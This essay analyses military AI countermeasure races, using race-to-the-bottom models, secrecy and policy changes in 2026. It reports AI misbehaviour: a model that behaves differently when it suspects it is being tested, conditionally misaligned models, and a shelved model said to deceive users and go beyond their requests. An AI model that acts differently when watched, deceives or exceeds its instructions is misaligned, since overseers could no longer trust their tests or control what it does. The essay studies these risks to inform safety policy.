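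How much a test reveals about a model's objectives depends on how often a misaligned model would pass it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would resist an outside attack 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model would resist it 90 percent of the time, passing lowers the chance of misalignment only to 9.5 percent, while failing raises it to 18 percent. Passing a direct test for bad conduct would lower the chance to 3.4 percent if 30 percent of misaligned models and 95 percent of aligned models would pass it.

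Even direct tests are less informative when a model recognizes that it is being tested. CNAS reports that in some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

A military needs evidence that its model can resist attacks by outsiders, but that resistance is weak evidence about the objectives the model learned in training. To find conditional misalignment, which appears only in response to certain cues, testers also need to know what was in the training data so that they can try questions that resemble it. CNAS recommends cryptographic methods that would let developers prove claims about their data without publishing it. Without such proof, a military that downloads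 an open-weight model has to guess which cues to test.

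## Does a countermeasure race push safety down or up?

Testing a model for hidden faults takes time, and a developer that stops to do it may fall behind one that doesn't. If each side cuts safety because it fears the other will, the result is a race to the bottom. Countermeasures complicate this argument because an unsafe system may also be easier for an enemy to defeat.

### The race to the bottom as a model

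Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care which of them succeeds if e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

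Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The formulas for all three cases that Armstrong and his co-authors consider give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

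| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. But ignorance can also be dangerous. Trager (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that discovers it is far behind may give up.

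A bigger potential disaster doesn't necessarily slow the race. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. A state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't avoid the catastrophe by holding back, and may lose the prize if it does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so a state that starts a race may create the threat it feared.

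### Laggards that gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state will use a technology before it understands the risks. In their model, two states learn about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weak version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

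In this model, a state that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one in a close race. If it is very hostile to the leader and its technology has a reasonable chance of working, it may gamble because waiting would probably mean losing. A state that has caught up has less reason to gamble, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits.

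This matters for countermeasures because they can put an evenly matched rival behind. Sabotage like that proposed in MAIM might persuade a badly damaged rival to give up, but a rival that lost only a few months might take more risks to catch up.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger, an effect called risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is low and each use of the most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster. Both states avoid that version if the chance is above about 20 percent and use it at every stage if the chance is below about 17 percent, so cutting the chance from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more likely overall. At high enmity, states are already more willing to take the risk, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

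### When attacks make safety pay

In Armstrong's model, safety only slows a team down. In a war, it may also help a system keep working under attack. A small change to the model allows for this, though it is only illustrative. Suppose each unit of safety costs one unit of speed but restores v units of performance under attack:

score = c − s + v × s = c − (1 − v) × s

Safety is now a handicap only when v is below 1. Consider two teams, each with a capability of 0.8, a careful one with a safety level of 0.9 and a careless one with 0.3. If v is 0.5, the careless team wins by 0.65 to 0.35, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If v is 1.5, the careful team wins by 1.25 to 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent.

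When teams choose their own safety without knowing anyone's capability, the balance becomes:

s = μ / (e × n × (1 − v))

With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, raising v from 0 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.83. Safety is complete once v reaches 0.5, rather than 1, because the teams also want to avoid a disaster and will accept a small handicap to do so.

A reader made a similar point in *AI arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong's model on the forum LessWrong. If AI has to be safe in some ways to be effective in the real world, developers will have an incentive to make it safe in those ways.

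Countermeasures can also lower enmity, e, because a state that is confident it can defeat its rival's AI has less to fear from the rival finishing first. But covert attacks can raise e by making the two sides more hostile. If v rises from 0 to 0.4 while e rises from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from complete to 0.83 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 17 percent, even though the attacks make safety more useful in battle.

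### Safety that opponents don't test

An opponent rewards only the kinds of safety that it tests, such as resistance to deception. It has much less reason to test whether a system protects third parties or stays under its owner's control. To separate the two, let r be resistance to attack and p be protection against these other harms:

score = c − (1 − v) × r − p

If the chance of disaster depends only on p, a higher v doesn't reduce it. Two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 still choose a p of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster even if nobody can fool either team's AI.

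Ordinary use may not reveal the problem either. Suppose an autonomous system goes out of control once in 10,000 missions. A force that flies 500 missions has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing it happen, so its commanders may conclude that the system is safe. Risk compensation makes this worse, because a force that trusts its AI to withstand attack will probably use it more.

The two kinds of safety overlap, for example when developers train a model to distrust unauthorized instructions. Developers who improve r for military reasons will therefore sometimes improve p too.

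Other safety measures reduce performance more under attack. Human approval is the main example, because it takes time and often depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. For such a measure, v is negative. If v is −0.5, each unit of safety reduces performance by 1.5 units, and two teams in the basic model would choose a safety level of 0.33 instead of 0.5.

### Haste and delegation

Jamming already gives militaries a reason to let drones act without supervision. The risk of losing contact created similar pressure to give up some control over nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe in advance to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, partly in case they couldn't reach him. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, he knew this increased the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war.

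A countermeasure race also creates pressure to rush repairs. Once an enemy has found a countermeasure, the old system works badly while the repair is being tested. If the countermeasure removes most of the system's performance, a commander will probably want to skip the tests.

The pressure to cut testing short is weaker for a new system that the enemy hasn't seen. If the enemy can't start work on a countermeasure until the system's first use, testing for another month delays the advantage but doesn't shorten it. This doesn't hold if the enemy may learn about the system from spies or is already working on something that would defeat it.

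### Secrecy, warnings and inspections

Some countermeasures, like zero-days, work only while they are secret. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines when a state should disclose such a capability in peacetime for political advantage.

Austin Long explained the framework on International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast episode. A state should consider whether it has other ways of doing the same thing and how quickly the opponent could fix the weakness:

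| | The opponent can fix it quickly | The opponent can fix it only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The state has no alternative | Keep it secret | Depends on the case |
| The state has alternatives | Depends on the case | Reveal it if there is something to gain |

In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this ability secret because it had few other ways of getting early warning of a major war and believed the Soviets could easily counter the tracking. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy then revealed it. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them and talked about it much more openly, because it thought the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was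 to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

Ukraine's jammers belong on the side of the table where repairs are slow, because Russia has to build and install new antennas. A flaw in a particular model is more like the submarine secret of the 1960s, because the model's owner may be able to block the attack within days of learning about it, and the attacker may have no other way in. States will therefore probably keep attacks on models very secret, as Britain did with Window.

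This secrecy can make accidents more likely. A state that discovers how to make a rival's model behave dangerously can't warn the rival without giving up the attack, even if the same fault could cause an accident that harms both countries. The model's owner also has a reason to hide accidents, because a full description would show enemies which inputs make the model fail. Other users of the same model may then discover the fault only when they have accidents themselves.

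Secrecy can even keep one part of a government from warning another. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, write that many people in classified war games don't have access to the most secret programmes. They are told only to trust that the capabilities exist, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Similarly, a cyber unit that found a flaw in a foreign model might not tell the people who test its own country's AI, even if that AI had the same flaw.

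Secret attacks can also make war more likely. If both sides have hidden ways of disabling each other's AI, each may overestimate how well its own AI will work in a war. Each may also overestimate its attack, which it may never have tried on the version of the model the enemy is using. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may underperform or fail completely.

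Inspections could also help a rival find attacks. An inspector who can run a model on any input has much the same access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo, which made attacks easier to find. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, but they won't learn how the developer tested it. In Armstrong's model, everyone is safer when teams hide how capable they are. States could in principle do this and still share information about dangers, but that is difficult when a detailed account of a failure is also a set of instructions for causing it.

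States can sometimes show that a capability works without revealing how. Green and Long describe how the United States let the Soviet Union know that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about the method. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. A state could similarly show that it can disable a model without explaining how. But the model's owner could study its records of the demonstration, and a false explanation would not help the owner prevent accidents.

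### How competitors behaved in 2026

The Department of War's January strategy treats slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In it, Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also wants the forces to send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", so he sees countermeasures as a reason to hurry.

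The US Navy later repeated the judgement about imperfect alignment in its strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy wants its ships to have language models and agents that keep working when the enemy jams or cuts communications. The Decoder also reports that the Trump administration shut Anthropic out of government systems after the company insisted on limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI then made a deal with the Pentagon that cites similar limits but relies on contract terms and technical safeguards.

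Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. The criticism is partly fair, because Hegseth orders officials to measure deployment speed, but he also orders them to measure effects on missions. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a rare loss of control.

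Together, the Pentagon and Navy strategies and the White House's June memorandum on protecting military AI from interference demand resistance to attack and loosen some other checks, as the modified model would predict. But these policies don't show that the military has fielded an unsafe system as a result.

AI companies have also changed their policies because of competition. In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of risk, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This argument is close to Armstrong's model, in which a team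 that chooses more safety than its rivals is less likely to win.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes restraints but also provides for published risk reports and outside review. But many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If they are right, other companies have less reason to rely on a competitor's promise to pause.

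OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The model was due in October 2026, and the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them. Earlier that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

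Holding the model back was a sacrifice for OpenAI, but perhaps not a large one, because the company had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so commercial competition gave OpenAI some reason to hold it back. A fault that customers never noticed, or a year's delay while a rival moved ahead, would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

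### Restraints that might last

An agreement not to attack the AI in nuclear command systems probably has the best chance of lasting. If false data made a rival's warning system report a missile attack, the state that supplied the data could be the first target, so even a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason not to interfere with that system.

The historical record is less encouraging. According to East German intelligence sources cited by Green and Long, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Green and Long also mention reported American efforts to use cyber and electronic attacks to disable North Korean missiles before launch. A government that expects nuclear war may see such an attack as its best chance of limiting the damage.

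An agreement would also face practical problems. The same satellites may carry both nuclear and ordinary military orders, so an attack meant to disrupt one could disrupt the other. A state can't easily prove that it has no hidden access to a rival's network. An agreement would therefore work better alongside precautions each state can take by itself, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch and maintaining several ways for leaders to reach their forces. Reliable communications would also reduce the pressure to delegate authority as Eisenhower did.

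States could also agree to report serious AI accidents after repairing the fault. By then the report would be less useful for attacking the model that failed, but other systems might still have the same weakness, and an enemy could use the report to confirm that its attack had worked. States would find it easier to accept reporting only accidents that plainly had no hostile cause, although investigators may not be able to rule out an attack.

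States could also trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side loses something if it ends. When the rewards of leading are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two states is the right size. In a countermeasure race, whatever the leader shares may also help the other state find weaknesses in the leader's own AI. The leader could share testing methods instead of models, but methods that are good at finding faults will also be useful to an attacker.
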